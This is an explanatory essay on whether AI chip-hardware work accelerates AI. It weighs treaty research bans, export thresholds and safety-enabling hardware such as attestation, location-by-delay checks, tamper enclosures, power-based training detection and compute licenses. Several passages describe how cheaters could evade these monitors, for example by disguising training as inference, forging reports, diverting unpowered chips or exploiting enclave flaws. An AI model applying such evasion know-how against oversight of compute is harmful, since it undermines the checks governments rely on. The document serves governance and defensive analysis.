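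A similar problem arises in safety research, which often makes AI more capable in general, a side effect called a capability externality. The AI safety researchers Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika ask whether safety work improves safety relative to general capabilities. A method that made a model more honest without making it smarter would do well by this standard.

In an Effective Altruism Forum post, Hobbhahn and Räuker describe how safety work can speed up capabilities as a side effect. People working on safety may discover a more efficient way to train models or set up a cluster of chips. Even if they keep the details secret, news of the result may be enough to speed up others. If a safety-minded group builds better hardware, for example, Nvidia may work faster because it knows the goal is possible. The research group EleutherAI made a stronger claim about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language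 model, arguing that more than 99% of the damage occurred when OpenAI published the paper. But EleutherAI wanted to release a similar model itself, so it had a motive to conclude that further releases would do little harm.

Where people do the work also matters. According to *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, another forum post, a leading AI lab will use its safety research to advance capabilities wherever it can.

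The result of a ratio test also depends on the units. Hobbhahn and Räuker searched an archive of research papers and found 533 on AI safety from 2021, compared with 35,000 to 47,000 on AI in general. Suppose a new tool makes safety researchers 10% more productive and other AI researchers 1% more productive. In percentages, this favors safety by ten to one. In papers, it favors capabilities, because it adds about 53 safety papers and roughly seven to nine times as many others (350 to 470), though neither papers nor percentages are a good measure of danger.

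Even with perfect units, a good ratio of safety speedup to capability speedup doesn't show that people will be ready in time. For example, a project might make technical safety research 20% faster and capability research 10% faster, but be unable to speed up passing laws and training inspectors.

| | Without the project | With the project |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research is finished | Month 48 | Month 40 |
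| Laws and inspectors are ready | Month 60 | Month 60 |
| Dangerous AI arrives | Month 60 | Month 54.5 |

The project speeds up safety research twice as much as capability research, yet it leaves the world worse prepared. The technical research would have finished early anyway, and the laws and inspectors are now more than five months late. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) makes a similar point about absolute speed, arguing that scaling up a technology slowly allows time for legal rules as well as technical solutions, and that harms may become harder to mitigate once the technology is in wide use.

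The same project would help if technical safety research needed 66 months and the laws only 40, because it would cut the research delay from six months to about two weeks. An engineer therefore needs to know which part of the preparation is slowest to apply the ratio test.

### Restricting chip research by category

Another approach is to list the kinds of research that people should not do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty written for MIRI. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the development of superintelligent AI, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require anyone who owns chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s to keep them in monitored data centers.

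Article VIII of the draft restricts research into AI algorithms and hardware, including advances in fabricating "AI-relevant chips or chip components" and the "design of more performant or more efficient AI chips." An international technical body would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring.

The engineer's power-saving chip falls under the second of these clauses. Scher and colleagues explain that efficient chips make a data center easier to hide because it uses less electricity. They think intelligence services could probably locate data centers as small as 10,000 H100s. At about 1.6 kilowatts per H100, such a site needs 16 megawatts. If the engineer's chips cut that by a third, a secret project could have the same computing power on about 11 megawatts. A calculation of how many days her chip saves doesn't include this harm, which is important mainly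 if governments sign an agreement that relies on finding data centers.

Article VII, by contrast, calls for research into better ways to verify how people use chips. Inspectors could also limit a chip's speed, arithmetic precision or link bandwidth to distinguish permitted from prohibited work. The two articles conflict when, for example, a chip has a new monitoring device but is also faster than its predecessor. The international body would have to decide such cases.

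The restrictions have changed since the earliest version. *Article VIII*, an undated and probably earlier text on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restricts all research into AI other than machine learning, and any improvement to the methods behind leading models that makes AI more capable or efficient. The 2025 report restricts only research that would "materially advance" toward superintelligence or undermine verification, and exempts work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. It restricts improvements to training methods only if they would increase capabilities "significantly" or reduce the computation required "dramatically."

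The two chip clauses are the same in both versions, and neither sets a minimum improvement. A chip that is 2% more efficient therefore fits the list in the 2025 report, though it probably doesn't "materially advance" anything. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, still names chip design and fabrication.

Later papers are less definite about chip design. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, writes that the restrictions would "potentially" cover AI chip design, and leaves open where the boundary should lie. *The Closing Window* (August 2026) gives general-purpose AI capabilities and distributed training as examples of research to restrict, but not chip design. These are only examples, so leaving out chip design doesn't show that MIRI's researchers have changed their minds.

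Scher and colleagues concede that the boundary is hard to draw. They call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea," and hope to keep the ban narrow outside AI even if it has to be fairly broad within AI. Scher suggests that researchers register their plans before starting, but admits that predicting the downstream effects of research is "inherently difficult." A reviewer who had to approve the engineer's project would have as much trouble estimating its effects as she does.

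Restrictions on chip research would be easier to enforce than a ban on algorithm research. Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models using less computing power than eight H100s provide. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small. Advanced chips, however, require design software from a few companies and a factory run by one of a few others. Scher suggests that inspectors work with both groups of companies and take finished chips apart to check them.

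Employees of hardware companies would be harder to monitor than technical staff at AI companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that hardware companies employ about a million people, while the top AI companies have some 5,000 technical staff. They suggest that monitoring the hardware companies may be cheaper than monitoring their individual employees.

### US export thresholds

US export controls already classify chips by performance, whatever the designer's purpose. The main threshold in the 2023 rule is a total processing performance (speed times bit width) of 4,800. Two officials with the same specification sheet should classify a chip the same way, and a company can't escape the rule by saying it designed the chip for safety research.

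But because the rule ignores purpose, a chip built to report its activities to inspectors may need the same export license as an ordinary chip of equal speed. Companies can also design chips to stay within its limits, as Nvidia did with the H20, and customers can make up for slower chips by buying more.

A fixed number also goes out of date as chips improve. The 2026 limit for case-by-case review of sales to China is more than four times the 2023 threshold. A designer who judged the danger of her work by the 2023 threshold would have to decide whether the danger had changed or only the policy.

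Export controls determine who may receive a chip, not whether anyone should design it. An American AI company can buy chips far above the threshold without an export license. If the engineer is worried about leading American developers, she can learn very little from a test designed to keep chips from other countries.

### An informal ranking of jobs

In *Will working here advance AGI?*, a LessWrong discussion from around 2022, one commenter ranked jobs by how much harm they do. Jobs on the capabilities teams of companies trying to build AGI rank worst, followed by pioneering machine learning research at other companies. Work on general machine learning tools and "computer hardware designed explicitly for ML" comes next. Earning money from the parent companies, or investing in them, ranks much lower.

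A pseudonymous LessWrong user, lc, probably wrote this ranking. Another participant in the discussion mentioned two opposing threads of advice, by lc and Logan Zoellner, and Zoellner's disagrees with the ranking. In *All of lc's Comments + Replies*, lc describes using AI models in a software-security product, which is relevant experience with AI but not with chips. No calculation supports the ranking, so it is better to treat it as one thoughtful person's opinion than as expert advice on hardware.

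The categories are also outdated. OpenAI designed its Jalapeño chip with Broadcom, so engineers at the two companies might have worked on the same circuit. The ranking could put the OpenAI engineer in the worst category and the Broadcom engineer two levels below.

Zoellner argued that nobody can know whether hardware, compilers or something else will take AI past the point of danger, so refusing such work does little good and requires a large personal sacrifice. But uncertainty about which field will be decisive doesn't make each field's expected contribution zero. If hardware has a one-in-five chance of being the binding constraint, an engineer can estimate her project's expected effect by multiplying the effect it would have in that case by one-fifth.

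When asked about Next Silicon, which makes supercomputer chips not optimized for neural networks, another commenter guessed that 40 people joining the company would be less risky than one person going into AI capability research. This too was only a guess, but it at least treats risk as a matter of degree.

### Five questions

These tests leave out much of what determines a project's effect. A better approach is to ask five questions:

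1. Which constraint does the project ease?
2. For whom does it ease that constraint?
3. How soon would others do the same thing?
4. What safety use needs it?
5. Could people have that safety use without the performance gain?

The first three questions help an engineer estimate how much the project speeds up AI. The fourth needs a fairly strict standard, because almost any chip improvement would help safety researchers a little. A safety use depends on the project only if that use would be impossible, or much less effective, without this particular technology. If a slower version would provide the same benefit, the performance gain needs some other justification.

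The three projects below show why the category tests are not enough. The hearing-aid chip in the table runs a small neural network at an assumed speed of 10 billion 8-bit operations per second.

| Project | MIRI's 2025 draft | Total processing performance | LessWrong ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-precision arithmetic unit | Restricted | Unchanged if speed doubles as bits halve | Machine learning hardware |
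| Optical link between chips | Probably restricted | Unchanged | Machine learning hardware |
| Low-power chip for hearing aids | Probably exempt as a specific application | 0.08, or 60,000 times below the 2023 threshold | Machine learning hardware |

The ranking puts all three at the same level, even though the hearing-aid chip will never be used in a data center. The earlier version of Article VIII has no exemption for specific applications, so it could also have restricted that chip as a "more efficient" AI chip.

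### A low-precision arithmetic unit

Suppose a team designs a unit that does 4-bit arithmetic twice as fast in the same space. This helps only where arithmetic limits the speed. In the earlier example of a rack of Nvidia chips, it would raise output by 9.6% with 1,000 users and not at all with 400.

A new number format could matter more than a faster unit. If models worked well with 3-bit numbers instead of the 4-bit numbers they now need, the numbers would take up a quarter less memory, the component in shortest supply.

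Almost anyone who runs large models in data centers would benefit, including the leading developers. Other chip designers would probably match the unit soon, because they have competed on low-precision arithmetic for years. If the unit adds 10% to the computing power of chips that supply a fifth of the world's AI compute, the gain equals about eight days of compute growth at the slower rate. If a rival would have offered the same thing eight months later, and powerful AI arrives three years after the launch, the gain shrinks to about ten hours.

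The unit has one possible safety use. Inspectors under Article VII could restrict a chip's numerical precision to separate AI work from other work. If the low-precision arithmetic is in its own unit, they could switch that unit off, and the chip would still run weather simulations well but run AI slowly. This requires a switch that the owner can't bypass, but it doesn't require faster arithmetic. The project speeds up AI slightly, and its safety use doesn't justify that.

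### An optical link between chips

An optical link eases the communication constraint. Suppose chips in a large training run spend 30% of their time waiting for data from other chips, and the link halves the wait. A run that took 100 days then takes 85, so the same chips do about 18% more work per day. If a fifth of the world's AI computing gets this gain, total compute effectively rises by 3.5%, which equals about 14 days of growth at the slower rate.

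The link mainly helps developers who spread their work over many chips. A small company whose model fits on a few chips would notice little difference. This extends the leaders' advantage, which someone who fears careless small projects might welcome, but someone who thinks the leaders are the main danger would count against the link.

Several companies are developing optical links or switches, so a rival might be one or two years behind. If powerful AI arrives three years after the launch, the optical hardware would then shift its arrival by one to five days. That is several times the shift from the low-precision unit, though neither technology counts toward the export threshold.

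The distance the link covers also matters. A link that connects chips in the same rack helps ordinary data centers, but one that works well between distant buildings could let a developer train a model across many small sites, which would be harder for inspectors to find. MIRI's draft restricts distributed training methods for this reason.

Inspectors could also use links for safety by limiting their bandwidth, because training a large model across many chips generally requires faster communication than running a finished one. But they could limit the existing electrical links in the same way. A faster link would also make cheating more rewarding, because removing the limit would restore more speed. To count as safety-enabling, the project would have to offer something current links can't, such as a trustworthy record of traffic between chips, and the team would still have to explain why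 that record required a faster link.

### A low-power chip for hearing aids

A hearing aid's chip can use a small neural network to separate speech from background noise. A more efficient chip helps wearers by using less of the device's tiny battery. It doesn't give AI developers more compute, so it has almost no direct effect on AI timelines, whether or not a rival would soon build the same thing.

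No AI safety application requires this chip, but that isn't an objection to it, because a project that doesn't speed up AI doesn't need a safety benefit to compensate. Much hardware work is neither accelerating nor safety-enabling, and trying to sort every project into one of those two groups may discourage useful work for no reason.

The main uncertainty is whether the technique could spread to data centers. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it later adds 10% to the performance of every AI chip in the world, and that nobody else would have found it for years. The average effect is then 1% of 38 days, or about nine hours. This nearly equals the effect of the low-precision unit after allowing for its rival, although the hearing-aid team never intended to work on data-center chips.

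The 1% is a guess, and the team can improve it by looking at how the chip saves energy. Circuits that save energy by running slowly suit a hearing aid, which has little to compute, but not an expensive data-center chip that has to do as much work as possible. Savings from moving less data in and out of memory are more likely to carry over to data centers. The team can simulate the circuit at data-center speeds to see whether it still saves energy. If a data-center company asks to license the design, the chance is well above 1%, and the engineers should answer the five questions again for the new customer.

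## Hardware built for safety and how it can also speed up AI

Chip engineers who want to do more than avoid harm can work on safety-enabling hardware, whose main use is to secure, monitor, verify or limit AI systems. Researchers call its building blocks hardware-enabled mechanisms. Most let a chip's owner prove something to an outsider, such as where the chip is or what it is running, and a few restrict what the chip can do. Many also have commercial uses, so hardware built for safety can speed up AI.

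### Proving what a chip is running

A chip's reports about itself are of little use to an inspector if the owner can forge them. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe the usual solution, remote attestation:

1. The chip holds a secret number, its private key, in memory that the owner can't read. The inspector has a matching public key.
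2. A protected part of the chip, called a secure enclave or trusted execution environment, takes a short digital fingerprint of the software that the chip loads.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint with its private key.
4. The inspector uses the public key to check that the signature came from that chip, then compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software.

The inspector learns which program is running but doesn't see the model or its data. An AI company could therefore prove that it ran an agreed safety test, or that a training run stayed below a legal threshold, without revealing its secrets.

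Confidential computing adds encryption, so that even the company operating the data center can't read a customer's data. Nvidia's H100 already has circuits for this. According to Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Nvidia's early version as of April 2025 worked within one server but not across the many servers of a large training run, and the company did not claim that it could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Attestation also provides no information about chips the inspector doesn't know about.

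### Measuring location by delay

A chip that can sign messages can also help prove where it is. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a fresh random message. The chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip can't be farther away than

distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

Light in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond. Since the signal has to go there and back, each millisecond of round-trip time means the other end is at most 100 kilometers away.

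Suppose a landmark server in Singapore gets a chip's reply after 4 milliseconds. The chip is within 400 kilometers. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometers away, so the chip isn't there or on the Chinese mainland. A cautious inspector could use the speed of light in a vacuum instead, which gives 600 kilometers and the same conclusion. If the chip took one of those milliseconds to sign the message, it is even closer.

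If a reply takes 25 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 2,500 kilometers away. It could be in Hainan, or it could be in Singapore on a congested network. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, a 2026 paper on checking rented chips, explains that a short delay is evidence of where a chip is, but a long delay isn't evidence that it has left. The method is more precise when the servers are closer. In the paper's tests, it located one chip to within 79 kilometers in a region with many servers, and another only to within 298 kilometers.

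In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) estimate the cost at under $1 million for the chip's firmware (its built-in software) and $2.5–12.5 million a year for a network of servers. Based on its latest quarterly revenue, Nvidia takes in $12.5 million about every 14 minutes. The main gap is that a chip can't respond until it is switched on, so smugglers could divert it while it is still in its box.

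Location verification is close to ordinary use. Developers have built a rough prototype for the H100, and in December 2025 Nvidia announced monitoring software that can estimate a chip's location from communication delays. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reports that the feature would come first to Blackwell chips. Nvidia describes the service as optional, and customers install it themselves. Alphabet tracks its own TPUs in a similar way to protect them from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

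### Enclosures that show tampering

Attestation and location checks both fail if someone can open a chip and extract its key. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive enclosure responds automatically to tampering. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes one that erases the chip's secret keys and can also disable the chip permanently.

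The enclosure protects a second component, the guarantee processor, which sits between the AI chip and everything else. The processor checks whether the chip's work follows agreed rules and signs a certificate if it does. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the design study, and Petrie and Aarne wanted such systems ready for large-scale use by 2027.

Enclosures of this kind exist for the small security processors that banks and others use to guard cryptographic keys. Petrie and Aarne found four products with the highest US security rating. An AI chip produces much more heat, so its enclosure must let that heat out while keeping tools away from the chip.

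For some agreements, a seal that only shows tampering may be enough. Suppose a company has secretly modified 1,000 of its 100,000 chips. If inspectors check 300 at random, the chance that they find at least one modified chip is

1 − 0.99^300 = 95%

A cheat who needs thousands of chips for a training run would have to fool the inspectors over and over. But the calculation assumes that inspectors know about all 100,000 chips and can recognize a broken seal.

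### Watching power and network traffic

Inspectors can also measure a data center from outside, without trusting its chips. Training usually repeats a cycle about once a second. In each cycle, all the chips calculate, which takes a lot of power, and then exchange results, which takes less. Running a finished model for many users has no regular cycle like this.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their detector told training, inference and other work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed the training by 28–69%. When each kind of disguise was new to the detector, it caught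 three of them at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth 48–88% of the time, and at least 98% after the researchers added another rule.

A probe on every chip would be hard to install and guard, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studied a single meter on a building's power supply. If the operator hid nothing, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false alarm rate. At that rate, every honest site would produce about three false alarms a day. With a full day of data and a much stricter threshold, the method still caught at least 87% of runs that used the best disguise the researchers found. An inspector watching 1,000 honest sites would then get about one false alarm a day, which seems manageable.

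These results come from simulated power data, and the method can mistake other work with a similar power pattern for training. Inspectors may also want to know more than whether a data center is training a model. A data center running thousands of AI agents that do AI research is doing inference, so its power use might look like that of a data center serving customers.

Network traffic could fill part of this gap. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the switches between chips could help classify the work by how the chips communicate. An inspector would learn roughly how many chips were working together and how they had divided the job. But a switch, unlike a power meter, normally belongs to the operator, so the inspector would need some way to trust its records.

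### Limits on links and on total work

O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to limit the links between chips, which matter more for training than for inference. In a "fixed set," the manufacturer assembles chips into a pod with fast links inside and slow links to the outside. With an "adjustable cap," chips check each other's identities and refuse to connect to more than an authorized number of other chips, which a regulator can raise or lower. In both designs, the regulator learns or decides how large a cluster can get.

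Suppose several pods jointly train a trillion-parameter model, and after each step every pod must send a two-byte correction for each parameter, or 2 terabytes per pod. At 100 gigabytes per second, the top speed of a modern Nvidia network card, this takes 20 seconds. At 1 gigabyte per second, it takes 33 minutes. Yet 10,000 users who each receive a kilobyte of text per second would use only 1% of the slower link. The limit becomes less effective as developers find ways to train with less communication, and O'Gara and colleagues expect this problem to grow.

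Offline licensing limits the amount of work instead. A regulator issues a signed digital license for a set amount of computation, and the chip slows down or stops when the license runs out. If a license covered one month of work at full speed, refusing to renew it would stop a constantly used chip within a month and a chip used half the time within two. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes this as a "controllable pause button." Intel already sells similar licenses, which unlock extra functions on some of its chips.

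The mechanisms are at different stages of development. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists power monitoring and physical inspection as deployable now. It lists software-based location checks, attestation with commercial enclaves and external limits on networking as near-term. Measuring computation on the chip itself, guarantee processors and licenses enforced by hardware still need research.

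### What the law may require

The United States may soon require some form of chip tracking. The Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The text released on December 8 requires businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*), but the House had not yet voted.

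The Chip Security Act might not put anything new inside a chip. The committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the government a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, but periodic on-site audits would also meet that requirement. Rehman objects that audits should be random or at very short notice, since a company that knows the date can prepare. The concern is realistic, as US prosecutors in 2026 accused three men of using non-working replica servers to deceive inspectors.

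The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, complains of a catch-22 in which the industry wants proof that tracking works worldwide before anyone may require it. Nvidia's software suggests that rough location checks are feasible, though it doesn't show how well they would work against a determined smuggler.

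### How safety hardware can speed up AI

Confidential computing could bring in new customers. A hospital that isn't allowed to show patient records to a cloud company, for example, might rent chips that keep the records encrypted. By the formula for a one-time gain, if such customers raised worldwide spending on AI chips by 1% and manufacturers could supply the extra chips, the world would reach a given level of compute about two to four days earlier. But while memory is scarce, new customers would mostly outbid existing ones and add little to total compute.

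Better security also gives a company more reason to spend billions of dollars on a model, because the model is harder to steal. Encrypted links between chips would help the leading developers in this way, but they would also slow down anyone who might otherwise catch up by theft.

Location checks could increase chip exports. Three companies that develop tracking technology told Congress that better verification would raise sales, speed up export approvals and open new markets, according to a 2026 report by the Chinese service of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, citing NBC. The companies stand to profit from the bill. O'Gara and colleagues, who have less to gain, similarly argue that a government that can confirm where chips are has less reason to restrict sales to countries that are neither allies nor adversaries. They add that the government would need to be extremely confident before relaxing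 existing controls.

The December bill would do little to open the Chinese market, because it would also ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. As long as chips are scarce, selling one to a legal buyer in Malaysia instead of a smuggler doesn't add to the world's compute.

### How it can slow AI down

The simplest way safety hardware can affect AI timelines is by adding cost, which slows AI down. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept hardware that adds 1–2% to their costs in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it and 20% if there were high-level support. These are design targets, and nobody has yet measured the cost of a complete system. If spending stayed fixed, making all AI computing 2% more expensive would delay any given level of compute by about 4 to 8 days. A 5% increase would delay it by 11 to 19 days, and a 20% increase by 41 to 73 days.

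Monitoring could have a larger effect on anyone who breaks an agreement. In small-scale tests by Kimpson and colleagues, the disguise most likely to evade their power meter needed 93–267% more compute to reach the same training result. With training compute growing fivefold a year, that would delay a violator by 5 to 10 months. The penalty might be smaller at full scale or with a better disguise.

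The most important effect of safety hardware may be to make an agreement to slow AI development possible. Two governments that would both prefer to go slower may race anyway if neither can tell what the other is doing. Hardware could let each check what the other is doing. MIRI's draft agreement therefore calls for research into verification.

As a rough calculation, suppose a new mechanism raises the world's AI compute by 1% through extra sales, but also raises the chance of a successful one-year pause by one percentage point. The expected delay from the pause is 3.7 days, close to the two to four days by which the extra compute speeds up AI. But the pause has a larger effect on risk. In Gan's scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe, 1% more compute adds about 0.1 percentage points of risk. If a one-year pause lowers the risk to 40%, a reduction of 35 points, then making the pause one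 percentage point more likely removes 0.35 points.

Both inputs are guesses, but the safety benefit is less certain than the commercial effects. Customers can use confidential computing whether or not governments agree on anything, whereas a link limit or a license does nothing for safety until someone sets a rule and enforces it. If the engineer thinks an agreement is very unlikely, she should give the commercial effects more weight.

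### Critics and the designers' replies

Companies worry that chips that report on their own work could leak trade secrets, and governments could use the same reports for surveillance. The designers of guarantee processors reply that the device can do the check itself and send out only a signed statement that the work followed the rules. A chip could also certify that it is in a permitted country without revealing its exact location. Without such hardware, inspectors might need more intrusive methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that they could read the code running on the chips, which requires little new technology but raises privacy and security concerns.

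The power to switch off chips is harder to make safe. An official who could disable a country's data centers would have enormous influence over its economy. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft Chip Security Act avoids mandatory kill switches and bars features that could disable a chip without due process. Nvidia said of its monitoring software, "There is no kill switch," in a statement to CNBC, which Vietnam Star republished. But Foster has told reporters that he plans a stricter bill that would require advanced chips to have a license to operate. His plan gives some support to critics who see location checks as a first step toward control of chips.

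Petrie and Aarne propose dividing the power by requiring several parties, chosen in advance, to approve any change to the rules. The guarantee processor's design would also be public, so outsiders could check randomly chosen chips against it. These measures would stop one government from acting alone, but they would not help if all the parties with a vote wanted to misuse the system, or if people who depended on the chips had no vote.

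A third concern is commercial lock-in. Chips generally accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so a rule that relies on firmware gives Nvidia more control over chips it has already sold. O'Gara and colleagues see this partly as a benefit, because companies could enforce their terms of service, such as by stopping customers from training AI on cheaper gaming chips. Those customers would have to pay more, which would slow AI slightly and make Nvidia richer. A separate guarantee processor that works with several brands of chip would reduce lock-in. Petrie and Aarne suggest building it into the network card, which some data center operators already replace with their own.

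Finally, the security may not be good enough. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that researchers sometimes find serious flaws in commercial enclaves, and that physical attacks are easier to carry out than to prevent. They recommend combining several kinds of evidence, so that a cheater would have to falsify all of them consistently. This can deter a cheater who fears discovery, but not a government that openly leaves an agreement. Only chips that stop working without permission would still restrain that government, and critics of centralized power have the most reason to oppose those chips.

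### A retrofitted meter and a new accelerator

Suppose the engineer has two more job offers. One company makes a power meter for existing data centers. The other is designing an AI accelerator with attestation, a guarantee processor and a tamper-responsive enclosure. The accelerator delivers 30% more performance per dollar than its competitors, before a 2% loss from the security features, and should account for a fifth of the world's spending on AI chips.

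| | Power meter | New accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to cooperate | Data center owners, or a government that can require access | The chip's designer and its buyers |
| What an inspector can learn | Whether a site is probably training a large model | Which software ran and how much computation it used |
| Can it enforce a limit? | No | Yes, if governments agree on one |
| Which chips it covers | Old and new | Only its own |
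| Shift from added computing power | None | 12–21 days earlier |

The meter adds no computing power and wouldn't make chips more attractive to buyers, although a government might allow more data centers if it could monitor them. The accelerator is faster and can prove much more, but its designers could put the same security features in a slower chip.

Her own effect at the second company depends on what it would do without her. If it would sell the faster chip anyway and she joins the security team, her work isn't responsible for the 12–21 day shift. The 2% cost of the security features reduces that shift by one or two days, unless they attract enough new buyers to make up for it. If she is a founder whose security plans persuade investors to fund an accelerator that nobody would otherwise build, the whole shift counts as her effect.

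Timing is a reason to prefer the meter to security built into chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add built-in security to all leading designs, and that older chips would stop being useful for leading models 2.7 to 3.9 years after that. If work started in January 2027, secure chips would replace older ones for leading models between late 2030 and late 2034. The older chips would still pose a risk then. If the world's compute grew 2.5-fold a year, they would make up only 3–8% of the total, but they could together do as much computation as all the world's AI chips could when the first secure ones went on sale. An agreement that covered only new accelerators would leave all of that compute unmonitored, and better algorithms would let a developer do more with it every year.
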